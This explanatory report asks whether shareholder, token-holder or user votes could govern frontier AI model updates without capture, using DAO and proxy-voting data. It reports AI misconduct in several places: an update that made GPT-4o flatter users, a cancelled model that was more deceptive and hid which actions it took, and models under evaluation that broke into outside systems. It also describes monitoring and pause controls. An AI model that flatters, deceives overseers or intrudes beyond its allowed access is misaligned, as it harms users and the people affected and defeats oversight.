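# Can stakeholder voting govern frontier AI model updates without capture by concentrated interests?

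## What counts as a model update, and who approves one now?

Stakeholder voting is a proposal to let people with a stake in an AI model vote on changes to it, as shareholders vote on company business and citizens vote on ballot measures. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, which a small number of companies build and sell access to. Supporters disagree about who should vote. Some would give the vote to a developer's shareholders or the holders of a tradable digital token, others to the developer's users or employees, or to the public.

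No leading AI developer decides model updates by stakeholder vote today. Executives and internal committees decide, under safety policies that each company wrote for itself. The case for a vote is that these people answer to a company, but their decisions affect many people outside it. One objection is that a rich or well-organised minority could take over the vote. This danger can be studied in company shareholder meetings and decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which both have a long record of voting by stake. Members of a DAO control its rules and funds through votes recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

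### The kinds of update

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. The developer adds safeguards around the weights, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access. Most developers also write a behaviour specification, which describes how the model should act. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. A model update is any change to a deployed model or to its rules, and there are five main kinds.

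The most visible kind of model update is a new model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, later that month.

Further training changes the weights of a model people already use, usually without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of this kind to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had started flattering users. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, repeats an example from CNN in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and the model replied, "I am so proud of you."

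Developers can also change the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks, after failures that its tests had missed, and then restored limited access with closer monitoring. Developers can also edit the behaviour specification, and an edit may be only a few paragraphs long. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec. The last kind of update is retiring a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days because users protested.

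These kinds of update differ greatly in frequency. *Proportional oversight* reports that leading developers released only a handful of new models in 2024 but updated them hundreds of times. The analysis behind the article covered 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. That averages one every three or four days across the five companies, or about one every seventeen days for each. The real rate was probably higher, since the article counts hundreds of updates in 2024 alone. Only 4.8% of the updates focused on safety and security, while 61.1% could increase systemic risk, meaning harm that spreads through the many products and services built on a model. OpenAI revised its Model Spec several times during 2025, and retirements tend to follow launches, as GPT-4o's did. Launches seem to have become more common since the period the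 changelogs cover, as one company released three new models in one month.

Small updates add up. In the same analysis, updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their first release, and 32.3% better at mathematical reasoning. A vote to approve a model at launch would therefore not cover the version people were using some months later. But voting on every update would mean a ballot every two or three weeks for each developer. *Proportional oversight* recommends full risk assessments for updates that add capabilities, features or platforms, and light checks or none for minor ones. A voting scheme would need a similar filter, and whoever ran it would have a good deal of power over which updates went to a vote.

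### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI described its current process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model moves through research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. The Astra models went through much of this process in the preceding months, while OpenAI was still tightening the rules.

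On 7 August 2026, with Astra still in development, OpenAI concluded that the model might have a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Several groups can stop a model at this stage. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A central system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, then cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to pause.

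In late September, OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that the guidelines would have several senior managers review this documentation, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and would let each of them veto the run. As a voting rule, this requires unanimity among a few executives. OpenAI described the guidelines as early and said it had begun to put them into practice and expected to revise them.

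Next, OpenAI's staff use the model in their ordinary work, where it can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Before this step, 日本時事新聞 reported, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real programming sessions. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different departments, may check the decision at any stage. Above it, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. Staff access can end after it has begun, as the July pause showed.

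Public release involves more tests, a published report of the results and, for the most capable models, trials by outside parties. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks, and a model at the "Critical" level needs such safeguards even during development. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and the board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) confirmed that this oversight extends to major releases. In 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model, and it also gave them the authority to delay a launch. The weak point is that the leadership can override the advisory group, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer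 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove that power.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It released the model that month with stronger safeguards. OpenAI planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but cancelled it in late September because it was more deceptive than earlier versions and, as Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, did not keep people informed about which actions it had taken. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quote in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agreed with the decision but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous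 product reaches the public. The objection applies equally to the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI decided through the same process.

After release, OpenAI's staff and AI agents look for users who misuse the model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. The company can restrict access or restore an earlier version, as it did with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company assesses risk under Californian and EU law, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* adds that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, though OpenAI still makes the decision.

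Other developers have published similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve of them. All twelve included some form of accountability, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish and follow such a policy, although they still set their own thresholds.

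In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for "democratic governance", by which it means common transparency rules and stronger public institutions that test models before deployment. It does not propose a vote by users or anyone else.

### Who could vote instead

A stakeholder is anyone who owns part of a model, works on it, uses it or is affected by it. Few people belong to all of these groups, so a proposal to give stakeholders a vote means little until it specifies which groups can vote.

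Shareholders are the easiest to enrol, because company law already gives them meetings and a register of owners. They normally vote in proportion to their shares, so a fund with a million shares outvotes a thousand people with one hundred each by ten to one. Some developers, including Anthropic, also have share classes with different powers. Token holders would also vote in proportion to their holdings of governance tokens, tradable units that each carry a vote in a DAO. Anyone with money can buy these tokens, often anonymously. A frontier developer would first have to create such a token and bind itself to respect the result of the vote.

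A vote of users could give each person one vote, and it would reach far more people. *Proportional oversight* refers to billions who depend on these models directly or through other products. But users are hard to count, because one person can open many accounts and pose as many voters, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. It is also unclear whether a hospital that builds a service on a model should count as one user or as all its patients. Employees are few, easy to identify and better informed than anyone else, but their pay, and often the value of their shares, depends on the company's success.

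The affected public includes people who never chose any involvement with the model. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kobie lists further intrusions by the company's agents into an Australian health statistics site and American government websites. The Hugging Face intrusion mainly involved a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a ballot held only before public release would not have protected the people it harmed. There is no register of affected people. They might vote through governments or be represented by a random sample. A few companies have tried public consultations on how AI should behave.

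### How a DAO vote works

DAOs have the most explicit voting rules of these settings, because software enforces many of them. In a hypothetical DAO with 10 million governance tokens, each worth $5, a member wants to loosen the rules on what a model may refuse to do.

1. Proposal. The member needs a minimum holding, here 100,000 tokens, to submit the text of the change. Members with fewer tokens must find backers.
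2. Record of holdings. Two days later the software records how many tokens each address holds. Only these balances count, so tokens bought afterwards carry no vote on this proposal, and a holder who sells the next day keeps theirs.
3. Voting period. For three days holders vote for or against, one vote per token. They may also assign their votes to a delegate, who casts them on their behalf, but usually only if they do so before the record.
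4. Quorum. The result counts only if holders cast a minimum number of votes, here 400,000, or 4% of all tokens. Suppose 250,000 vote for and 150,000 against. The proposal reaches the quorum exactly and passes with 62.5% of the votes cast.
5. Timelock. The change waits a further two days, so that members can inspect it and, if they object strongly enough, sell their tokens and leave.
6. Execution. The software carries out the decision, for example by moving money or replacing a line of its own code.

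Turnout was 4% of tokens, and holders of 2.5% of them decided the matter. The opponents helped the proposal pass by voting, because the supporters' 250,000 votes alone would not have met the quorum. Some DAOs avoid this by counting only votes in favour towards the quorum, which in this case would have required 400,000 votes in favour.

The last step works poorly for AI. A blockchain can move its own funds, but a frontier model runs in a company's data centres, where staff must install the new weights or edit the specification. The company has to follow the vote only if a contract, charter or law requires it to. The whole sequence takes a week, which is reasonable for a new behaviour specification but too slow for a run that OpenAI's teams should pause within half an hour.

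### What capture means

Capture occurs when a narrow interest uses a vote's own rules to get a decision that benefits itself at the expense of those the vote should serve. It differs from fraud, such as forging ballots or hacking the count, because a captured vote can be valid in every formal respect.

Capture is also different from concentration, which is an unequal distribution of votes. If a founder holds 60% of a DAO's tokens but uses them for years in ways that suit every other member, the DAO is highly concentrated but not captured. A DAO whose tokens are spread among thousands of small holders can still be captured if an outsider borrows enough of them for one afternoon. Researchers often report concentration as a stand-in for capture because it makes capture easier and is simpler to measure. Losing a vote doesn't prove capture either. If users choose a more cautious model by 55% to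 45%, the minority may be annoyed and even right, but nobody has turned the vote against the people it was meant to serve.

Whether a vote has been captured depends on whom it is meant to serve. Shareholders who approve a profitable but risky update have not captured a vote meant to protect investors, but the same approval would be a clear case of capture if the developer had presented the vote as a safeguard for the public.

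A narrow interest can win a majority by buying votes, either by purchasing the tokens or shares that carry them or by paying holders to vote its way. In the invented DAO, 250,000 tokens would cost $1.25 million at the starting price, and somewhat more once large purchases pushed the price up, but the buyer could sell them again afterwards. Borrowing the tokens would be much cheaper. Only the balance at the time holdings are recorded counts, so an attacker could borrow them for a day. At 10% interest a year, that loan would cost about $340, although the lender would also want collateral. A narrow interest could also gather votes without holding any tokens if many holders delegated their votes to it, because they trusted it or didn't watch how it used them.

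Founders can entrench their control from the start, most often through dual-class shares, which give their own stock more votes per share than everyone else's. They then don't need to win anyone over later, and other holders can rarely undo the arrangement. Low turnout makes all the other routes to control easier, and it can be enough by itself to let a small organised group win a vote that most holders ignore.

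### Five tests

Five questions help to judge any voting scheme for model updates. Three concern capture, and two concern whether a vote free of capture would be worth having.

1. Who holds the votes? This is the question of concentration, and the answer should count people or organisations where possible, because one holder may use many addresses.
2. Who uses them? A broad electorate protects nobody if a few large holders cast most of the votes.
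3. What does a majority cost? The relevant sum is the cheapest route, including borrowing, set against what the decision is worth to the buyer. An attack costing $1 million is expensive if the prize is a small grant, and trivial if it is a rule that decides which companies may use a leading model.
4. Can voters judge the question? GPT-4o is a warning here. In its May 2025 account of the failed update, OpenAI reported that the users who tried it beforehand had seemed to like it, and that a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery. Much of the evidence on a dangerous capability is also confidential, so voters may have to rely on the developer's summary of it.
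5. Does the vote include those whom the update affects? A shareholder ballot with dispersed ownership, high turnout and well-informed voters could pass the first four tests and still give no say to a hospital patient whose records an agent has copied.

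## How concentrated is voting power in DAOs, and how many holders vote?

A DAO's token balances, delegations and ballots are mostly public, so it is unusually easy to find out who holds its votes and who uses them. Several research teams have measured both. In a typical DAO, a handful of addresses hold most of the voting power, and holders vote with only a few per cent of the tokens. It is harder to establish how much harm this does.

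### Measuring concentration

List the voters from largest to smallest, and write s₁ for the largest voter's share of all votes, s₂ for the next voter's share, and so on. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI sums the squares of holders' voting shares, which gives large holders far more weight than small ones. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equal voters that would produce the same score, so an HHI of 0.1 is equivalent to ten equal voters and an HHI of 0.25 to four.

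The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of voters who together hold half or more of the votes:

N = smallest k for which s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ ≥ 0.5

A similar formula gives the number of largest delegates whose votes are enough to meet a quorum. Here w₁ is the number of votes that the largest delegate can cast, w₂ the number for the next, and q is the quorum:

Q = smallest k for which w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ ≥ q

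*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) calls Q the "effective quorum coalition", but the term only means that the delegates' votes are added together, and doesn't imply that they act together. If Q is 1, the largest delegate can meet the quorum alone but may still lose the vote.

Suppose a DAO has 1,000,000 tokens. One holder has 300,000, ten holders have 30,000 each, and 40,000 small holders have 10 each. Its HHI is 0.3² + 10 × 0.03² + 40,000 × 0.00001², or about 0.099, roughly the same as for ten equal voters. The small holders own 40% of the tokens but add only 0.000004 to the HHI. It takes the largest holder and seven of the next ten to pass half the tokens, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 8.

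If all eleven large holders vote but only 5% of the small ones do, the small holders cast 20,000 of the 620,000 votes. The largest holder then needs only one of the next ten to vote the same way to reach 310,000, half of the total.

| | All tokens | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000,000 | 620,000 |
| Largest holder's share | 30% | 48.4% |
| HHI | 0.099 | 0.258 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 8 | 2 |

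The two columns differ even though nobody bought or borrowed a token. The largest holder would lose this vote only if all ten of the next-largest holders and most of the small holders who voted opposed it. Turnout was 62% when measured by tokens but only 5% when measured by holders, and a DAO could truthfully report either figure. If the quorum were 4% of tokens, or 40,000 votes, the largest holder could meet it alone, while the 2,000 small voters together would fall 20,000 votes short.

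### Concentration and turnout in 54 DAOs

Madhwal and colleagues collected their data on 5 October 2026 from Tally, a website that DAOs use to manage delegation and voting. They started with all 7,864 organisations listed there and removed test projects, duplicates, organisations that had never had a proposal and other unsuitable entries. That left 636, most of which had no match in a database of token prices. The final sample was 54 DAOs, of which only 25 had completed a vote in the previous year.

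The researchers counted votes after delegation, and had data on delegates for 52 DAOs. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled 41.6% of the delegated votes, the five largest 88.7% and the ten largest 97.8%. The median HHI was 0.252 and the median Nakamoto coefficient was 2, both very close to the right-hand column of the example. But the HHI varied widely, from 0.024 to 1, where one delegate holds all the delegated votes. In the most dispersed DAO, it took 15 delegates to reach half of the votes.

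The quorum results are more worrying, because a quorum is supposed to stop a few people deciding for everyone. Of 49 DAOs, 38 had enough delegated votes to meet the quorum, and in 24 of those (63%) the largest delegate could meet it alone. The proportion was almost the same among recently active DAOs (14 of 23). In the other 11 of the 49, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated. Only 14 of the 49 DAOs therefore had a quorum that was within reach and required more than one delegate. Raising the quorum would not necessarily help, because it could push more DAOs into deadlock.

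Turnout was low. Across up to 20 recent votes in each DAO, median turnout was 4.3% of all tokens, and the median number of addresses voting was 3.2% of the number of registered delegates. The averages were higher, at 9.4% and 8.3%, because a few DAOs had much higher turnout. Both medians are rough, because the total supply includes tokens in the DAO's own treasury that normally shouldn't be used to vote, and the second figure compares past voters with today's list of delegates.

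Studies that used other denominators also found low turnout. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. One found that participation had fallen over time to 1–2% of eligible voters. Another put the average at 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in traditional corporations, and a third found that fewer than 10% of tokens were used to vote in Uniswap and Compound, two large financial DAOs. Balietti and colleagues attribute the low turnout to causes including voter fatigue and technical barriers. Fatigue would be a serious problem for a developer that updates its models every two or three weeks.

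A larger membership doesn't seem to make voting power less concentrated. Madhwal and colleagues compared the market value of 28 DAOs' tokens with their governance. More valuable DAOs had more delegates and more token holders, with rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.61 (1 would mean a perfect match in ranking). But the correlation between market value and the HHI was only −0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate link, but nothing in it suggests that an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users would end up with dispersed votes just because it was popular.

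In the DAO of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, the votes cast have been more concentrated than the votes delegates hold. Curialab's *Quantifying Decentralization* calculates an HHI of about 0.022 for delegated votes in 2024, which looks very dispersed, although the ten largest addresses controlled nearly half of them. For votes cast on 66 proposals, the HHI was mostly between 0.15 and 0.25. Concentration tended to be lower when small delegates made up more of the electorate, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). By mid-2025, the votes cast were less concentrated than at any earlier time, even though small and mid-sized delegates were leaving the DAO.

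### How a DAO's own rules concentrate votes

Some of this concentration comes from how founders first distribute tokens, usually with large allocations to investors and contributors. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that the voting rules add to it. The researchers read the software of 48 active Ethereum DAOs, chosen for their large treasuries, and recorded token balances on 1 September 2025. In 39 of the 48, the top ten token holders had more than half of the voting power. The researchers examined three rules, each with a sensible purpose.

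In 36 of the DAOs, holders must register a wallet before voting. Registration is mainly meant to exclude tokens that nobody should vote with, such as those in the treasury or those promised to staff who have not yet earned them. Even so, five DAOs allowed votes with unearned tokens, and one allowed votes with treasury tokens. On average, holders had registered only 21% of the outstanding tokens, a count that leaves out treasury and unearned tokens. Only four DAOs had more than half registered, and two of those register holders automatically.

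Two DAOs check people's legal identity, the most direct defence against false identities. Goldfinch, a lending platform, lets anyone own its token but requires an identity check to vote, and only 0.43% of its tokens were registered. Nexus Mutual requires the check before anyone can own a token, and most of its tokens were registered. This suggests that the timing of the check greatly affects how many tokens are registered. An AI developer that verified users when they opened an account would probably lose fewer voters than one that asked for a passport before each ballot.

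Some DAOs use staking, which gives votes only to people who lock up their tokens for a time, so that an outsider can't buy tokens, vote and sell them the same week. It seems to work, since none of the DAOs in the sample that used staking had suffered this kind of takeover. But most holders don't want to lock up their tokens. In the 15 DAOs that required staking to vote, the median share of tokens staked was 27.4%.

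Four financial DAOs pay their stakers a share of profits and, to reward patient voters, give the most votes to those who lock tokens for longest, up to four years in three of them and one year in the other. Intermediaries lock tokens on customers' behalf, pass on most of the profits and issue a substitute token that customers can sell at any time. The intermediaries keep the votes, which has given a single organisation a majority or nearly one in each DAO: Convex controlled 53% of the votes in Curve and 46% in Frax, StakeDAO had 57% in Angle, and Aura had 65% in Balancer.

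**Delegation** is meant to give a say to holders who don't have time to follow every proposal. Pahari and colleagues compared the ten largest voters after delegation with the ten largest who vote directly. In a fifth of the DAOs, the delegates' combined share was more than 5 percentage points higher, and in Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, it was 19.5 points higher. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, there was hardly any difference. Most DAOs require holders to give all of a wallet's votes to one delegate. The trading platform 0x lets holders divide their votes among several delegates, and it was the only DAO where delegation left votes less concentrated.

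A frontier developer would need some version of these rules to decide who may vote and to stop people buying votes at the last minute. The DAO evidence suggests that each rule would exclude many ordinary voters, so the developer should measure each rule's effect before relying on it.

### Does concentration harm a DAO?

Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, published in the journal *Management Science*, offer the most direct test. They begin with a model of a platform that has many small users and one large holder, whom they call a whale. Someone proposes a change that would make the platform worse for its users but would bring the whale a private benefit. The users all vote against it, so the whale has to buy enough tokens to reach half. It does so if

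B > θ × P × y + C

where B is the private benefit, θ is the fraction of the platform's value that the change destroys, P is the value of a token without the change, y is the number of tokens the whale starts with, and C is the extra cost of buying votes and selling them afterwards.

Suppose each token in the example electorate is worth $1 and the change would destroy 20% of that value. The largest holder would lose $60,000 on its own tokens, and everyone else would lose $140,000. If the change gave the largest holder a private benefit of $80,000, it would go ahead as long as trading cost less than $20,000, even though the DAO as a whole would be worse off. To reach half of all tokens, it would need to buy 200,000. But if only 620,000 votes were going to be cast, it would need just over 20,000 tokens from people who don't vote, so low turnout makes the attack far cheaper than in the model.

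A larger stake gives the whale more to lose but leaves fewer votes to buy. A holder with 30,000 tokens would lose only $6,000 but would have to buy 470,000 more, while one with 600,000 already has a majority but would lose $120,000. In the model, harmful votes are most likely when the whale has a mid-sized stake, if buying tokens in bulk is expensive enough.

Han, Lee and Li then tested the model on 570 DAOs that voted through Snapshot, a website that records votes off the blockchain to avoid fees. Their data ran from July 2020 to September 2024. The average HHI of votes cast was 0.32, and the top three voters cast 67.6% of votes on average. An average of 363 addresses voted in each DAO each week, but the median was 28. The researchers measured growth as the weekly change in the dollar value of assets deposited on each platform.

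They report that when the HHI was one standard deviation (0.27) higher, deposits grew 3.9 percentage points less the following week. That is large relative to average growth of −0.9% a week, but it leaves out the curve in their equation. As the model predicts, the harm from further concentration shrinks as the HHI rises and disappears at about 0.67. With the curve included, the same increase from the average DAO's HHI corresponds to about 1.2 percentage points less growth.

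To test whether concentration was the cause, the researchers used airdrops, in which a DAO gives tokens away free. The HHI fell by about 0.07 after airdrops. The researchers repeated the analysis using concentration predicted from airdrops, platform size and token price, and again found a curve. However, the turning point calculated from the coefficients is an HHI of about 0.17, below the median of 0.24. Taken literally, that would mean growth rises with concentration in most of the sample, so the airdrop test supports the main result less well than the researchers suggest.

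Three conditions softened the effect. Concentration did less harm on larger platforms, where a whale has more to lose. It also did less harm when tokens were illiquid, meaning that large purchases move the price sharply, because this makes votes expensive to collect. When the top three voters held less than half the votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in illiquidity was associated with growth 2.4 points higher, but this benefit disappeared once they held a majority. DAOs that required staking grew 5.6 to 7.2 points faster per week than those that did not. Some of this difference could be automatic, since staked tokens may count as deposits, but the number of users also grew 3.5 to 5.7 points faster.

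The staking result is hard to reconcile with what Pahari and colleagues found in Curve and the other three DAOs. Locking up tokens should make a voter care about the long term. But Convex votes with tokens whose profits go mostly to its customers, who have no vote and can sell at any time. Staking may still help on average, since only a few DAOs are known to have this problem, but copying the rule without limiting intermediaries would be risky.

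Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable link between concentration and token returns. Their evidence is weaker than the Snapshot study's because they compared voting power in October 2026 with prices going back to 2021. Growth is also an imperfect guide for AI, because a model update can attract users and still harm people outside the platform, and neither deposits nor token prices would reflect that harm.

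### What the records leave out

These studies count addresses rather than people. An exchange such as Binance may hold tokens for thousands of customers in a few wallets, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is. Holders who use several addresses make it look less concentrated. Pahari and colleagues found that centralised exchanges held over 10% of outstanding tokens on average. In 14 of the 36 DAOs with registration, exchanges and lending services held more tokens than voters had registered.

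The effect on the measures can be large. If the largest holder in the example were an exchange that never votes, and the count left it out, reaching half of the remaining 700,000 tokens would take all ten middle holders and 5,000 small ones. This would raise the Nakamoto coefficient from 8 to 5,010, but among votes cast it would rise only from 2 to 6. Votes cast are therefore usually a better guide than tokens held, although neither measure shows when one person holds several wallets. If three of the ten middle holders were the same person, the coefficient for all tokens would fall from 8 to 6.

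Exchanges could also start voting. In 2022 Binance registered to vote in Uniswap, then withdrew after a public outcry, saying it had registered by mistake. Binance is also the largest holder of tokens in Lido, which doesn't require registration, and Pahari and colleagues believe it could guarantee the outcome of votes there. They suggest exchanges should pass votes on to their customers, as some stockbrokers do.

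The samples also don't represent all DAOs. Tally mostly covers votes recorded on a blockchain, Snapshot covers votes held off it, and failed projects tend to drop out. A list of voters also doesn't show who wrote the question. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) reports that the proposer's own choice and an option's position on the ballot are associated with how people vote.

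Large holders may not act together. Madhwal and colleagues say their figures don't show coordination or capture, and Curialab concluded that several competing blocs usually decide votes in Arbitrum. But Balietti and colleagues review studies that found groups of voters who regularly voted together, including in MakerDAO, which runs a digital currency. Documented takeovers are better evidence of whether large holders act together than concentration, which shows only how few people would need to agree.

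Large holders might also be the best people to decide, because they have the most money at stake and so the most reason to study a proposal and reject a harmful one. Balietti and colleagues count this among the main advantages of DAOs. The model by Han, Lee and Li partly supports it, since a whale with a large enough stake loses more from a bad decision than it could gain. This no longer holds when the whale can profit in some other way. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) found that voters with more than 5% of the votes on a proposal controlled 76.2% of the voting power in decisions. According to Balietti and colleagues, the same research found that people who managed proposals earned 9.5% more than the market by trading on inside information.

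With a frontier model, outside profits could be much larger. A cloud company, a competitor or a big customer might gain more from a looser safeguard than it would lose on its tokens. Even a holder with no such interest would only have a reason to protect the token's price, which would protect the public only to the extent that harming people lowered that price.

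## Do shareholder votes give outsiders a say over AI developers?

Company shareholders cast a much larger fraction of their votes than DAO members do, and several frontier developers now have public shareholders. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta listed long ago. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, listed in June, and Anthropic followed in November. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in these companies, but outsiders gain little influence by doing so. Founders control a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic, and shareholder meetings don't decide on model updates.

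### Who votes

Most shareholders of American companies vote by proxy, sending instructions before the meeting instead of attending it. Broadridge, which processes these instructions for banks and brokers, separates the votes of retail investors (individuals with their own accounts) from those of institutions such as pension funds and fund managers. In the first half of 2025, when most companies held their annual meetings, retail investors voted 28% of their shares and institutions 76.6%, according to Tae, Callan and Donowitz in *Data and Insights on Corporate Governance Developments*. Broadridge's *ProxyPulse* shows that both figures have fallen, from 30.1% and 83.0% in 2021. Tae and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to smaller institutions, particularly at small companies, so it may have had little effect on large AI developers.

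Institutions also own most of the shares, 71% compared with 29% for retail investors, according to *Proxy Voting Statistics & Trends* (Morrison, 2025). Multiplying each group's ownership by its turnout gives its share of the votes cast.

| 2025 | Shares owned | Turnout (% of own shares) | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 71% | 76.6% | 87% |
| Retail investors | 29% | 28% | 13% |
| All | 100% | 62.5% | 100% |

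Retail investors owned more than a quarter of the shares but cast only about one vote in eight. Even so, total turnout was around 62%, far above the median token turnout of 4.3% in the DAOs on Tally. Institutions have staff whose job is to vote, and many have a legal duty to vote in their clients' interests, while DAOs have few members like that.

Retail turnout seems to have changed little in 2026. Randall (2026) reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, using Broadridge's data, that retail investors owned 6 billion more shares than in 2025 and voted 2 billion more. That is one extra vote for every three extra shares, so overall turnout should be between 28% and 33%, probably near the bottom of that range.

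Broadridge's *2026 Proxy Season Key Stats and Performance Ratings* gives a much higher figure, an average quorum of 84%. Quorum here means the shares represented at a meeting, whether or not their owners expressed a view. American brokers may vote customers' shares without instructions on routine matters, such as the choice of auditor, and those shares count towards the quorum. An AI developer could therefore report 84% participation even if many of its shareholders had never looked at the ballot questions.

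### Index funds, proxy advisers and who they answer to

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, so a saver who invests in one indirectly owns a little of each company. But the fund is the legal shareholder, and its manager normally casts the votes. Savers mostly choose these funds for their low fees, so a manager can vote on behalf of millions of people who have never considered its views on AI. No single manager dominates the largest developers, however. At Alphabet, for example, the largest disclosed outside holder was BlackRock, with 2.5% of the votes in April 2026.

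Managers who own shares in thousands of companies can't study every ballot, and most annual meetings take place within a few months of each other. Many managers therefore pay proxy advisers, chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, to analyse the questions and recommend how to vote. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that results differed sharply depending on what ISS had recommended. Advisers and investors may object to the same things, though, so this doesn't prove that ISS decides votes. Its influence also seems to be shrinking. *2026 Proxy Season Review* (Marchis-Mouren and Lapore, 2026) found that advisers' recommendations were less decisive in 2026 than before, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season* describes growing regulatory pressure on advisers through 2025 and 2026. Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026) argue in *2026 Proxy Season Trends*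 that the old voting blocs are breaking up, which makes results harder for companies to predict.

Fund managers have also begun to pass some of their votes on to investors. Randall reports that more than 900 funds offered this by June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. Vanguard's programme, the largest for individuals, lets investors choose a general voting policy for their portion of a fund, but not vote on particular questions. Vanguard (2026) reported that 507,000 investors took part in 2026, up from 82,000 in 2025, and that their holdings had risen from $9 billion to $151 billion.

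This is rapid growth, but $151 billion is less than 4% of the roughly $4 trillion that was eligible. Investors holding 38% of the $151 billion chose a policy of voting with each company's board, and those holding 28% chose Vanguard's own policy. Only 35% went to the other options, or about 1.3% of the eligible assets. Among investors under 30, 38% picked a policy focused on environmental and social issues, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. Vanguard plans to extend the programme to all its US equity index funds in 2027, so the programme's effect could grow considerably.

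A different change helps boards directly. In September 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, allowed ExxonMobil to offer retail investors a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. Investors can cancel the instruction or override it for a particular vote. If many companies did the same, retail turnout would rise, but the extra votes would mostly go to management. An AI developer that offered its users a similar instruction could report high turnout without persuading them of the merits of any proposal.

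### Alphabet's founders against everyone else

Turnout matters little at Alphabet because some shares carry more votes than others. Class A shares have one vote each and trade on the stock market. Class B shares have ten votes each, and insiders hold almost all of them. Alphabet gives its employees Class C shares, which have no votes.

At the record date for Alphabet's June 2026 meeting, Class B stock made up 6.9% of shares but carried 58.9% of the votes. Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes. Together they had a majority, so Alphabet's Nakamoto coefficient was 2, the same as the median DAO's on Tally.

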